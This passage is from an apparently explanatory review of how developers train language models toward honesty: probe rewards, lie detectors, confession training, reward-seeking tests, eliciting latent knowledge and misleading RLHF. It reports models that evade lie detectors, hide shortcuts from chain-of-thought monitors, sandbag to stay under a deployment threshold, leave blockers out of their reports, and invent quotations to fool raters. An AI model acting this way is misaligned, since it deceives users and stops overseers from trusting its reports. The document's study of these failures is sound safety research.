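The third condition was how closely training kept the model to its starting point, which β controls. At a sensitivity of about 70%, GRPO produced undetected lies in about 90% of answers when β was below 0.05, and its deception rate fell towards zero as β increased. At a sensitivity of about 90%, β made much less difference, and with DPO it made no significant difference.

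The honest models are encouraging, but in most of these runs some lies would have earned more reward than honesty. The models stayed honest because training did not find those lies or because the β penalty discouraged them. Stronger training could remove this protection. When Cundy and Gleave gave GRPO a more accurate reward model, deception generally increased. They also expect larger models to learn from fewer examples of successful lies, although they saw no clear trend among models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their starting models had already been trained to be honest, which probably helped keep them honest.

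### How the two designs differ

| | *Features as Rewards* | Lie-detector study |
|---|---|---|
| Source of truth labels | Gemini with web search | Background information in each example |
| What the probe judges | Whether a claim is false and whether the model dealt with it | Whether an answer is a lie |
| What earns the most | A convincing correction | An undetected lie |
| Activations the probe reads | The original model's, for every new passage | The original model's, for the dataset answers only |
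| Main failure | Withdrawing true claims | Lying when detection is too weak |

Both designs reward whatever gets a good probe reading, so both are vulnerable to the probe's errors. *Features as Rewards* does not separately reward deception. In the lie-detector study, however, labellers prefer undetected lies to the truth, so the model has an incentive to evade the detector throughout training. A developer could remove this incentive by rewarding undetected lies no more than the truth, but that would require labellers who do not prefer the lies, and the detector is used because such labellers are expensive.

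### Reading a frozen copy or the model in training

A developer can apply a probe to the activations of the model being trained or to those of a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the same text. Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy for the reward so that training could not change the activations being scored. After training, the same probes gave almost the same results on the trained model, with about 23% of caught hallucinations fixed and 32–33% correctly retracted in either case.

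Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared the options in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* and found that the more important choice is how training uses the probe's score. A developer can treat the score as a fixed number attached to the text, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, or let training adjust the activations directly to improve it.

In one experiment, a model could solve a number puzzle honestly or open a forbidden file containing the target number. With ordinary GRPO, it soon opened the file every time. Every reward that used a probe nearly eliminated this behaviour, and honest solutions rose to 96–98%. But when training could adjust the activations directly, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, while in the other versions it ended at 87–90%. A newly fitted probe was 97–98% accurate in every case.

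A second experiment trained Mistral 7B to give fewer harmful answers. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1, and the AUROC measures how well the original probe could still detect harmful text from the trained model's activations.

| Readout used in training | Harmfulness | Original probe's AUROC | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% |
| Live, with direct adjustment of activations | 0.16 | 0.64 | 98% |
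| Live, as a reward only | 0.01 | 0.84 | 80% |
| Frozen copy, as a reward only | 0.01 | 0.84 | 80% |

The live and frozen readouts did equally well when used only as rewards, though both models refused more safe requests. The directly adjusted model also used a different kind of probe, but when Fel and colleagues used that probe only as a reward, its AUROC stayed at 0.84–0.86. Each setting had a single run, and the experiments concerned rule-breaking and harmfulness, so the results may not carry over exactly to truth. *Drop the Act* (2026) found a similar result when it used a fixed probe to filter out reasoning that a model wrote after settling on its answer. The probe ranked test answers perfectly throughout training, while such reasoning became less common.

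Direct adjustment can improve honesty if the developer keeps updating the probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), this raised Qwen3 14B's honesty on 100 MASK questions from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and new probes could still detect dishonesty afterwards. When the probes were kept fixed in the paper's harmfulness experiments, harmful behaviour persisted even after the training penalty had fallen to zero.

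These failures are compatible with the good results from frozen copies because the methods froze different things. The unsuccessful method froze only the probe, so training could still change the activations it read, whereas Prasad and colleagues froze both the probe and the model that produced the activations. However, a frozen copy may lack knowledge the model gains later in training, so its readings could become an outdated guide to what the trained model believes.

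Refitting the probe is also risky because each new fit depends on labelled examples. Jayabahu compared fixed and refitted probes on a Llama model, using different instructions for the same game. Under one set of instructions, both probes were perfect on conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals the fixed probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted probe had one of 0.080. A developer who refits a probe during training therefore needs labelled examples in which the truth differs from the answer the model has a reason to give.

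Some critics think developers should never train on signals from a model's internals, because they may need the same signals to check the model for deception. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, replies that the technique could be very helpful for safety and that it would be a mistake not to find out whether it is. Nanda is unsure whether using it in the most advanced models would do more good than harm, and expects it to be hard to add to the systems that currently train them. A reasonable precaution is to keep some detectors out of training and use them only to test the finished model, as Cundy and Gleave also recommend.

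## Rewarding a separate report of what went wrong

A model can mislead people about its own work as well as about the world. For example, it might write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A web search can't reveal such faults, but the model often has the information needed to identify them, because its earlier reasoning and answer are still in the text it is processing. A developer can therefore ask for a second output that describes how the first one fell short, and reward that output only for honesty.

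OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of this method, which OpenAI calls confession training. OpenAI tested it on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, using relatively little computing and data.

### How confession training works

1. The model answers a request, and the usual reward scores the answer for correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
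2. A system message asks the model for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have followed and assesses whether it followed each one. It also lists any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate judge model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, whether the assessments are accurate and whether it covers the uncertainties.

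The confession's score has no effect on the answer's reward. A model that cheats on a programming test therefore keeps its reward for passing and can get another for admitting it cheated. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where people can report themselves and keep what they gained. According to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, OpenAI used the confession step 25% of the time and did not train the model on the task itself in those cases.

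### Why admitting a fault may be easier than hiding it

The judge of the confessions also makes mistakes, so a model might learn to fool it too. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is still the easiest way to earn the confession's reward. In their example, a model given a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of writing a solution that passes the tests and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a cheat, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Suppose denying the cheat would also fool the judge of the confession half the time. An honest admission still earns more on average if the judge accepts it more than half the time.

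Let v be the probability that the judge accepts an honest admission and f the probability that it accepts a false denial. If the cheating answer has already earned 1 and an accepted confession earns another 1, the model expects 1 + v from admitting the cheat and 1 + f from denying it. Admitting is better when

v > f

The answer's reward appears on both sides and cancels out. If the developer instead took that reward away after an admission, the model's expected reward would be v for admitting and 1 + f for denying. Since v cannot be greater than 1, admitting could never earn more than denying.

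Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect v to be high. A model that cheated on purpose can point to the line of code where it cheated, and a judge can check one specified fault more easily than search an answer for every possible fault. The model can offer stronger evidence when the cheating is more blatant and deliberate. Bottman and Oblomkov's checker relied on a similar asymmetry to confirm bugs in programs.

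The argument is less convincing about f. OpenAI contrasts a truthful account with a fabricated story that must be coherent enough to pass the judge, but a model can often hide a fault without telling a story. If it invented one figure in a long document, it could leave that out of the confession, and a judge that had not noticed the invention would probably accept the omission. With v at 0.95 and f at 0.93, honesty still earns more on average, but the difference is so small that the training signal is weak. Confession training should therefore work best when the judge can see enough of the model's work to catch a false denial.

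### The experiment with a weak judge

OpenAI tested the argument by using a weaker model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even when the number was wrong. It had noted in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate them.

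During training, the answers looked increasingly accurate to the weak judge, but a stronger evaluator found that they were becoming less accurate. The confessions improved over the same period. By the end, the model admitted nearly every failure to follow the word counts. In the chef example, it reported that it had annotated the sentences but that the first did not appear to have 12 words.

A model could also reach a high admission rate by confessing to everything. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because Barak and colleagues report that the confessions were also highly accurate when the model had followed the instructions. The experiment is good evidence that a judge too weak to grade an answer can sometimes still train a model to describe that answer honestly. However, the kind of fault it covers is easy to describe and easy to recognise once pointed out. A weak judge could find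 it much harder to confirm an invented figure or a subtle error in a proof.

### What training without ground-truth labels means

OpenAI states that confession training works without ground-truth labels, which record whether the model actually followed an instruction. For many tasks nobody has these labels, and a developer who had them could penalise violations directly. Barak and colleagues point out that this lets developers add confessions to all their ordinary reinforcement learning tasks instead of building special tests with known violations. The model then doesn't learn to confess only in situations that look like safety tests, and honesty training can grow with the rest of training.

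But the method still needs truth labels. A confession contains statements such as "the answer did not follow the second instruction", and the judge's score depends on whether it considers them accurate. The right verdict no longer has to be known in advance, because the judge can decide after reading the model's own evidence. This makes the verdict easier to reach and probably more reliable.

The judge's errors can therefore still affect what the model learns. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Canberra", and the judge believes the capital is Sydney. The judge would give a confession a low score if it said the answer was accurate and a high score if it admitted a factual error. A model that could predict this mistake would get more reward by confessing to an error it had not made. The weak-judge experiment doesn't rule this out, because the judge there had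 trouble counting but didn't have a fixed false belief that the model could exploit.

### How often failures went unreported

OpenAI tested the trained model on datasets that differed from the training tasks and were designed to provoke scheming, cheating, violations of instructions and hallucinations. Averaged across the tests, the probability that the model failed to comply and then did not confess was 4.4%.

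This figure is a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions. The model would have left one violation in ten unreported if 44% of the answers broke an instruction, but four in ten if only 11% did. To judge how far to trust a confession, a developer needs to know what share of violations the model reports for each type of failure.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training, using a somewhat improved version of the method. A judge model sorted the confessions by how they treated the bad behaviour each test was designed to provoke. A confession counted as a full admission only if it linked the behaviour to a failed instruction. The other categories were for confessions that mentioned the behaviour elsewhere, expressed doubt about whether it had happened, left it out or denied it.

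When the bad behaviour had occurred, full admissions became significantly more common after training. The largest change was that the model now admitted failures it had previously only expressed doubt about. When the behaviour had not occurred, the model already tended to deny it correctly or not mention it. Training changed this little, so false confessions did not rise much. The results varied considerably between tests, and the rate of full admissions fell on a test of deliberate underperformance.

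### Faults that confessions miss

A confession can report only what the model recognises as a fault. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed violations to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. (The ML Safety Newsletter attributes all of them to confusion, a slightly stronger claim than OpenAI's.) If OpenAI is right, the missed violations are mostly failures of knowledge rather than honesty. Confirming this would require estimating what the model believed in each case, since a model that concealed a fault well would also look confused.

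This matters most for hallucination. A model that invents a citation and has some grounds to doubt it can honestly confess the doubt or the invention, but a model that sincerely believes a false date will honestly report that the date is correct. Confession training also leaves the answer's reward unchanged, so a reward that favours guessing will still favour it. The method can reveal some hallucinations after they occur, but OpenAI describes it as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis that does not prevent bad behaviour.

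The test where full admissions fell was about sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The model learns that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer some questions wrongly. Barak and colleagues read the confessions that counted as failures and found that most were borderline. In these, the model admitted submitting incorrect answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit.

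They call this an apparent regression, and a strict judge may have exaggerated it. But a developer most needs to know the motive, which is missing. If a confession lists wrong answers without explaining why the model gave them, the developer could conclude that the model lacks an ability it has. The confession would conceal the motive by omission, even though every statement in it was true.

The fixed format also means that a model might report honestly on the faults it is asked about and still not mention a kind that nobody thought to include, as Barak and colleagues warn. A model's chain of thought can reveal such faults because it has no fixed list of topics. But OpenAI found that confessions also worked when the model had answered without written reasoning, so they could remain useful if future models reason in ways that people can't read.

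Barak and colleagues also compared how useful confessions and chains of thought were to a monitor. The tests mostly measured whether the monitor could detect that an influence, such as a hint or a bias, had affected an answer. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though in some cases the confession improved detection. They consider these tests a poor match for confessions, because being influenced by a hint is not necessarily wrongdoing.

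A confession may have an advantage over an outside monitor because the model that writes it also wrote the answer, and can draw on the activations it had while doing so, including any reasoning it never put into words. Barak and colleagues had not yet tested whether this access makes a model's confessions about its own answers more accurate than its confessions about another model's.

### When mentioning a shortcut lowers the reward

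Disclosure was not protected in this way in a Google training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with it became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

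The fall in hacking-related words was therefore a misleading sign of improvement. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, there would be 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would fall only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty did not take the reasoning into account. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Google compared only two small runs, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a larger model. A decline is what one would expect from the reward, and Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

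Similar accidents have affected production models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function when training Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected a much smaller number of episodes for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. These errors show that a developer can apply this pressure without intending to. Exposure alone doesn't show that the models learned to hide anything, because the effect depends on what the reward function did with the reasoning.

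Penalising the individual answers that a model confesses to would undermine confession training. The model would again lose reward by admitting faults, so it would have much the same incentive to avoid detection as a model trained against a lie detector. A developer can instead use confessions to discover that a task rewards cheating, and then repair the task.

### Honesty that depends on what the grader wants

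A model might also write honest confessions only because it expects the judge to reward them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this kind of motive. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers had to change the model's beliefs about the grader to tell them apart.

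They fine-tuned two copies of each model, each on a different set of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One set stated that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but never how AI models responded, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers used fine-tuning rather than putting this information in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test.

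Each copy then faced a programming task in which it could either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break that promise in order to complete the task. The models came from an early and a late point in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3 and included no safety training. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

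| Point in training | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise more reliably than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested only under that condition would have concluded that training had made o3 more honest. The other condition shows that o3's honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In many cases, the model stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning.

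The documents probably had side effects. For the early version, both sets lowered the rate of broken promises well below its previous level, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty and promise-keeping more prominent in general. This makes the individual percentages less reliable than the difference between the two conditions.

The promise experiment fits a broader pattern. Across 14 programming tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. This trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little during training. Højmark and colleagues also examined gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted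 its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results come from versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaved, and the experiment did not test confessions. But the results do make accurate confessions harder to interpret. A model that wants to be honest and a model that wants the judge's approval would both confess truthfully when they expect the judge to reward honesty. Only the first would be likely to confess if it believed the judge preferred reports that admit no faults. Developers could test which motive a confession-trained model has by giving two copies of it opposite beliefs about the judge and comparing how often each admits its faults.

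### Obstacles that models leave out

Recent models sometimes fail to report problems they encountered, even when they take fewer improper actions than earlier models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) classes such cases as "blocker deception".

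OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. This suggests that the models often had the information they left out and could report it. Adding instructions also takes far fewer resources than further training, although it helps only in products that include them.

A truth label on each claim would miss many of these omissions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of five files, one of which is missing, and the model accurately summarises the other four without mentioning the gap. Every sentence is true, but the user will probably assume that the summary covers all five. A confession is better suited to such omissions because it has to list the instruction to summarise all five files. The model would then have to either admit that it had not followed the instruction or state something false.

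## Truth labels from checkers who know less than the model

A model's confession points to something its judge can check, such as a line of code or a missing file. For most truth labels, the checker must judge the answer without such evidence. As models improve, checkers will more often lack information that the models have, and the models may also learn which mistakes checkers tend to make.

### An engineer who misses subtle bugs

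Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem with code review. A model classifies programs as correct or faulty, and an engineer supplies the labels. The engineer judges easy programs correctly but misses well-hidden bugs. If the training set contains only easy programs, an honest model, which reports the truth, and an evaluation simulator, which predicts the engineer's verdict, give the same answers and receive the same reward. Their answers differ only later, on a program with a bug that the engineer would miss, which the honest model classifies as faulty and the evaluation simulator as correct.

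Now suppose that some subtle bugs get into the training set. The model gives a program a probability p of being faulty. The engineer flags a share d of the faulty programs of this kind and never flags a correct one. The answer "faulty" then matches the label with probability pd, and "correct" matches it with probability 1 − pd, so "faulty" earns more only if

p > 1/(2d)

An honest model would say "faulty" whenever p is above 0.5. If the engineer catches 90% of these bugs, "faulty" earns more reward only when p is above 0.56, which makes little difference. If the engineer catches 60%, p must be above 0.83, so a model that is 75% sure of a bug earns more by calling the program correct. If the engineer catches 50% or fewer, "faulty" never earns more, even when the model is certain there is a bug.

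Whenever the engineer misses a bug, they pass a faulty program, so these errors all favour the same answer. As a result, an engineer who labels most programs correctly and catches more than half the bugs can still train a model to pass programs that the model thinks are probably faulty. The randomly flipped verdicts in the earlier example did not cause this problem because they were equally likely to err in either direction.

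### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the original problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and noted that other researchers had raised similar ones. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The forecast would still look fine, but the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, because otherwise it could not forecast the picture correctly.

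The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases in which people can be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of events into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in the building, the translator looks through those points for the diamond.
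- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. It reports a safe diamond whenever the tampering would fool that person.

Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator extends the human simulator to checkers that aren't people. Christiano and colleagues observe that even one labelling mistake favours the simulator over the translator, because only the simulator reproduces it. If the labels contain no mistakes, the simulator and the translator fit them equally well, so the labels alone do not determine which one training will produce.

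### The three theorems

Friedl and colleagues turned this argument into theorems. Let x be the model's input, Y the true answer, E the checker's verdict and D the model's answer. P stands for the real probabilities and P_M for the model's. The reward is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Answer it gives |
|---|---|
| Truthful | Y |
| Honest | The y with the highest P_M(Y = y, given x) |
| Evaluation simulator | The y with the highest P(E = y, given x) |

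Honest and truthful answers coincide if the model has enough information and ability. It has enough information if x settles the question, meaning that for every x that can occur, one answer y* has P(Y = y* | x) = 1. Friedl and colleagues measure ability by regret, which is how much less reward a model gets than the best possible policy would. They build on a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which implies that if a model's regret stays below δ however circumstances shift, its probabilities are wrong by at most Cδ, where C is a constant. The model then gives the true answer a probability of at least 1 − Cδ and any other answer at most Cδ. If Cδ is below ½, the true answer is the model's best guess, so an honest answer is also true.

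A program and its specification determine whether the program is correct, so code review meets the condition on information. The theorem also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of the information it has, but a real model can be given the whole program and still fail to find the error.

The next theorem concerns learnable mistakes. A checker makes one if, for some x in training, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth:

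argmax P(E = y, given x) ≠ argmax P(Y = y, given x)

The average reward for answering y is P(E = y, given x), so in these cases giving the engineer's verdict earns more than telling the truth. A model that always earns the highest possible reward must give the verdict, even if it is capable enough to believe something else, and is therefore an evaluation simulator. Greater ability makes this worse, because a weak model that cannot predict the engineer's misses might report bugs that a stronger model would leave out.

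The impossibility theorem applies to training in which every label is correct. Suppose the checker would still make a mistake on some question outside the training set. Matching the truth and matching the checker's verdict then require the same answers throughout training but different answers on that question. If, for all the developers know, the training method might produce either of two equally capable models, it may produce the simulator, which aims to match the verdict.

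This result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. It gives no probability of failure, so it would apply even to a method that produced an honest model 999 times in 1,000. The proof depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, so developers would benefit more from knowing which of the two models training tends to produce.

Economists have designed ways to reward honesty, but these work only as long as the rewards continue. For example, an auctioneer can set rules under which bidders do best by revealing what an object is worth to them, but the auctioneer must then give the winner the object. Friedl and colleagues point out that a deployed model gets no reward for an honest answer. Its honesty depends on the goal it acquired in training.

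### What relaxing the assumptions would allow

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| Training depends only on the model's behaviour | Developers could use the model's activations to tell apart two models that give the same answers, if they can read its beliefs reliably |
| Training is indifferent between equally capable models | A built-in preference could make the honest model more likely, or the simulator |
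| The checker errs on some question outside training | If it never errs, the simulator's answers are as good as honest ones |
| The model and its developers describe the world with the same variables | The problem gets harder, because an honest answer may have no definition if the question matches nothing in the model's picture of the world |
| The answer does not affect the fact in question (needed for the first two theorems) | Later work covers part of this case |
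| The model gives its best guess, without probabilities | Honesty needs another definition, and scoring rules become relevant |

Dropping the assumption of indifference is the most tempting option, since real training methods are more likely to find some solutions than others. A developer could add a reward term that favours honest reporters. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss one such term, a bonus for reporters whose answers vary more. The bonus is meant to work because a simulator gives the same answer whenever two situations look alike to a person, while an honest reporter's answer changes with the hidden facts.

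A dishonest reporter can also get the bonus by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers then vary as the bonus requires, but they don't depend on whether the diamond is there. If simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge, this method is too.

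Training might also favour the simulator. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a simplified mathematical model to compare reward-seeking, which means reasoning about how to get reward, with habits that earn reward without such reasoning. In this model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. With enough variety, it dominates by the end of training even if it is very rare at first. Intuitively, working out what the grader will reward is useful on every task, while a habit suited to one kind of task helps only there. However, the model doesn't establish how strong the effect is in real training.

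Real models do reason about their graders. In further tests by Højmark and colleagues, the early and late versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%. In one transcript the researchers selected, the user asked for an odd number, but attached data indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model decided to satisfy the grader.

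Reward-seeking and evaluation simulation both make a model's answers depend on the grader's standards, though they differ slightly because a model could predict verdicts without any notion of reward. Adding more varied training questions may not remove this dependence, because a model that predicts the grader well will score highly on the new questions too. The new questions help only if some of their labels differ from the answers such a model would give.

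### Raters with three to ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when training rewards answers that look correct to people. They used two tasks:

- A model based on Llama 2 7B answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and gave them three minutes to judge each answer.
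- A model based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B solved programming problems. Ten students with experience of Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could write their own tests.

Training used automatic rewards instead of human ratings. For the stories, the reward came from a reward model trained either on ratings of similar arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming problems, a solution earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated at 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

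The researchers then compared the raters' verdicts with answer keys and full sets of tests. The last column of the table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
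| Stories, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. After the model was trained on ratings of arguments, the raters' judgments were less accurate than a coin toss. The raters had not become careless, since on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

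The trained models' errors were harder to spot. The story model invented statistics and quotations that supported its answers, and it argued more consistently for wrong choices. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that raters looked for. One of its faulty programs passed every test that the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a correct reward, given only for choosing the right answer or passing all the official tests. Accuracy improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that raters approved increased much less than with the flawed reward. This is good evidence that the flawed reward made the errors more convincing.

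### A failed replication

A later critique weakens the evidence from the story results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training program had cut the stories to under 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

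Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences. With roughly the original setup, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then gave the model and the reward model the full stories, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

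They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but their own experiments do not fully support this. When they kept the newer model and cut the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the model or the prompting must have mattered too. They had enough compute for only a few runs and did not repeat the human study. On the programming task, the training program had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws accounted for most of that result.

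A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original authors. They argue that truncated text is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters with no time to check a long source. They still maintain that the deception was unintended.

The reply is reasonable about the reward model, because hurried raters often do judge an argument without reading its source. But it doesn't address a problem that matters more for this question: the language model usually lacked the evidence too. A model that invents a quotation when it can't know the answer is bluffing, but it isn't hiding the truth. The story experiment therefore shows what can happen when neither the model nor its checker knows the answer, and provides little evidence about a model that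 knows more than its checker.

The programming experiment comes closer to that case, since the model could usually read the whole problem and the reward tested only part of what mattered. Even there, nobody measured whether the model recognised its own bugs. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had detected deliberately planted bugs in another model almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993), but it did little better than guessing on their own model's faulty programs. The model may have known that its programs were wrong without the probe detecting it, or it may not have known.

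### Proof checkers

Some checkers can grade a model that knows more than they do because they don't need to understand its answers. In a formal language such as Lean, every step of a proof has to follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. A program checks the steps one at a time, so it can grade mathematics that no person could assess quickly. The proof's persuasiveness doesn't affect the result, which matters because models can write convincing proofs of false claims. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from 2025. A hurried referee might accept such a proof, but a proof checker without bugs would reject it.

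The checker's verdict E always equals the truth Y when the question is "does this proof establish this statement?", so predicting the checker and reporting the truth are the same policy during and after training.

The weak point is the statement to be proved, which may not capture what the developer wants. Suppose a developer wants a sorting program but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the model can prove that it does, so the checker correctly accepts a useless program. If a person or another model translates ordinary questions into formal statements, the model being trained can learn the translator's mistakes as easily as the engineer's.

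A failed proof does not show that a statement is false, so a developer who rewards "I could not prove it" has to balance the rewards as Bottman and Oblomkov describe. JURY-RL rewards a majority answer only if it has a formal proof, so it does not label unproved answers as true, but the model learns nothing directly from true answers that JURY-RL cannot prove.

### Critics and debates

When no proof is available, another model can help the checker. A critic model might find an input that makes a program fail, so the engineer only has to run the program on that input. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and attack the weakest steps in each other's arguments. The judge may then need to settle only one disputed step.

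In the code-review example, a critic that raises the engineer's catch rate from 60% to 90% lowers the threshold for saying "faulty" from 0.83 to 0.56, close to the honest threshold of 0.5. But if the critic also leads the engineer to flag 30% of correct programs, the threshold falls to (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 0.33, and the model does best by calling some programs faulty that it thinks are probably correct. A developer therefore has to measure false alarms as well as missed bugs.

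Early experiments on debate had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate did help judges who could not read the whole story. Wen and colleagues (2024) noted that most studies of assisted checking had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter most here.

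OpenAI's 2025 confession experiment with a weak judge offers more recent support, but only for errors that are easy to confirm once the model has pointed them out.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that breaking a harder question into parts helps only if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole. They add that experts will still disagree about some parts, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another.

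The other obstacle is combining the results of the parts when their errors are correlated. Suppose ten studies each have a one-half chance of wrongly clearing a dishonest model. If their errors are independent, all ten will clear it about once in 1,000 cases. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and would all clear the model if it were, the risk is about 10%, a hundred times as high. Treating the errors as independent would then badly understate the risk, even if every study were otherwise sound. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for debate and decomposition do not handle such correlations satisfactorily.

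### Why labels fall behind first on open-ended questions

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, whose results people can verify, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to label. For example, most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they cannot state a rule for it. Labels are unreliable on the fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a body of research implies.

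These tasks have no test to run and no formal statement to prove, and a critic can often offer only another argument. Experts may agree because they share a mistake. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, so a panel of them would have marked its existence as true. Later experiments corrected the error. Bowkis and colleagues warn that errors in AI safety research may not be corrected this way, because the first clear sign of one could be a dangerous system already in use.

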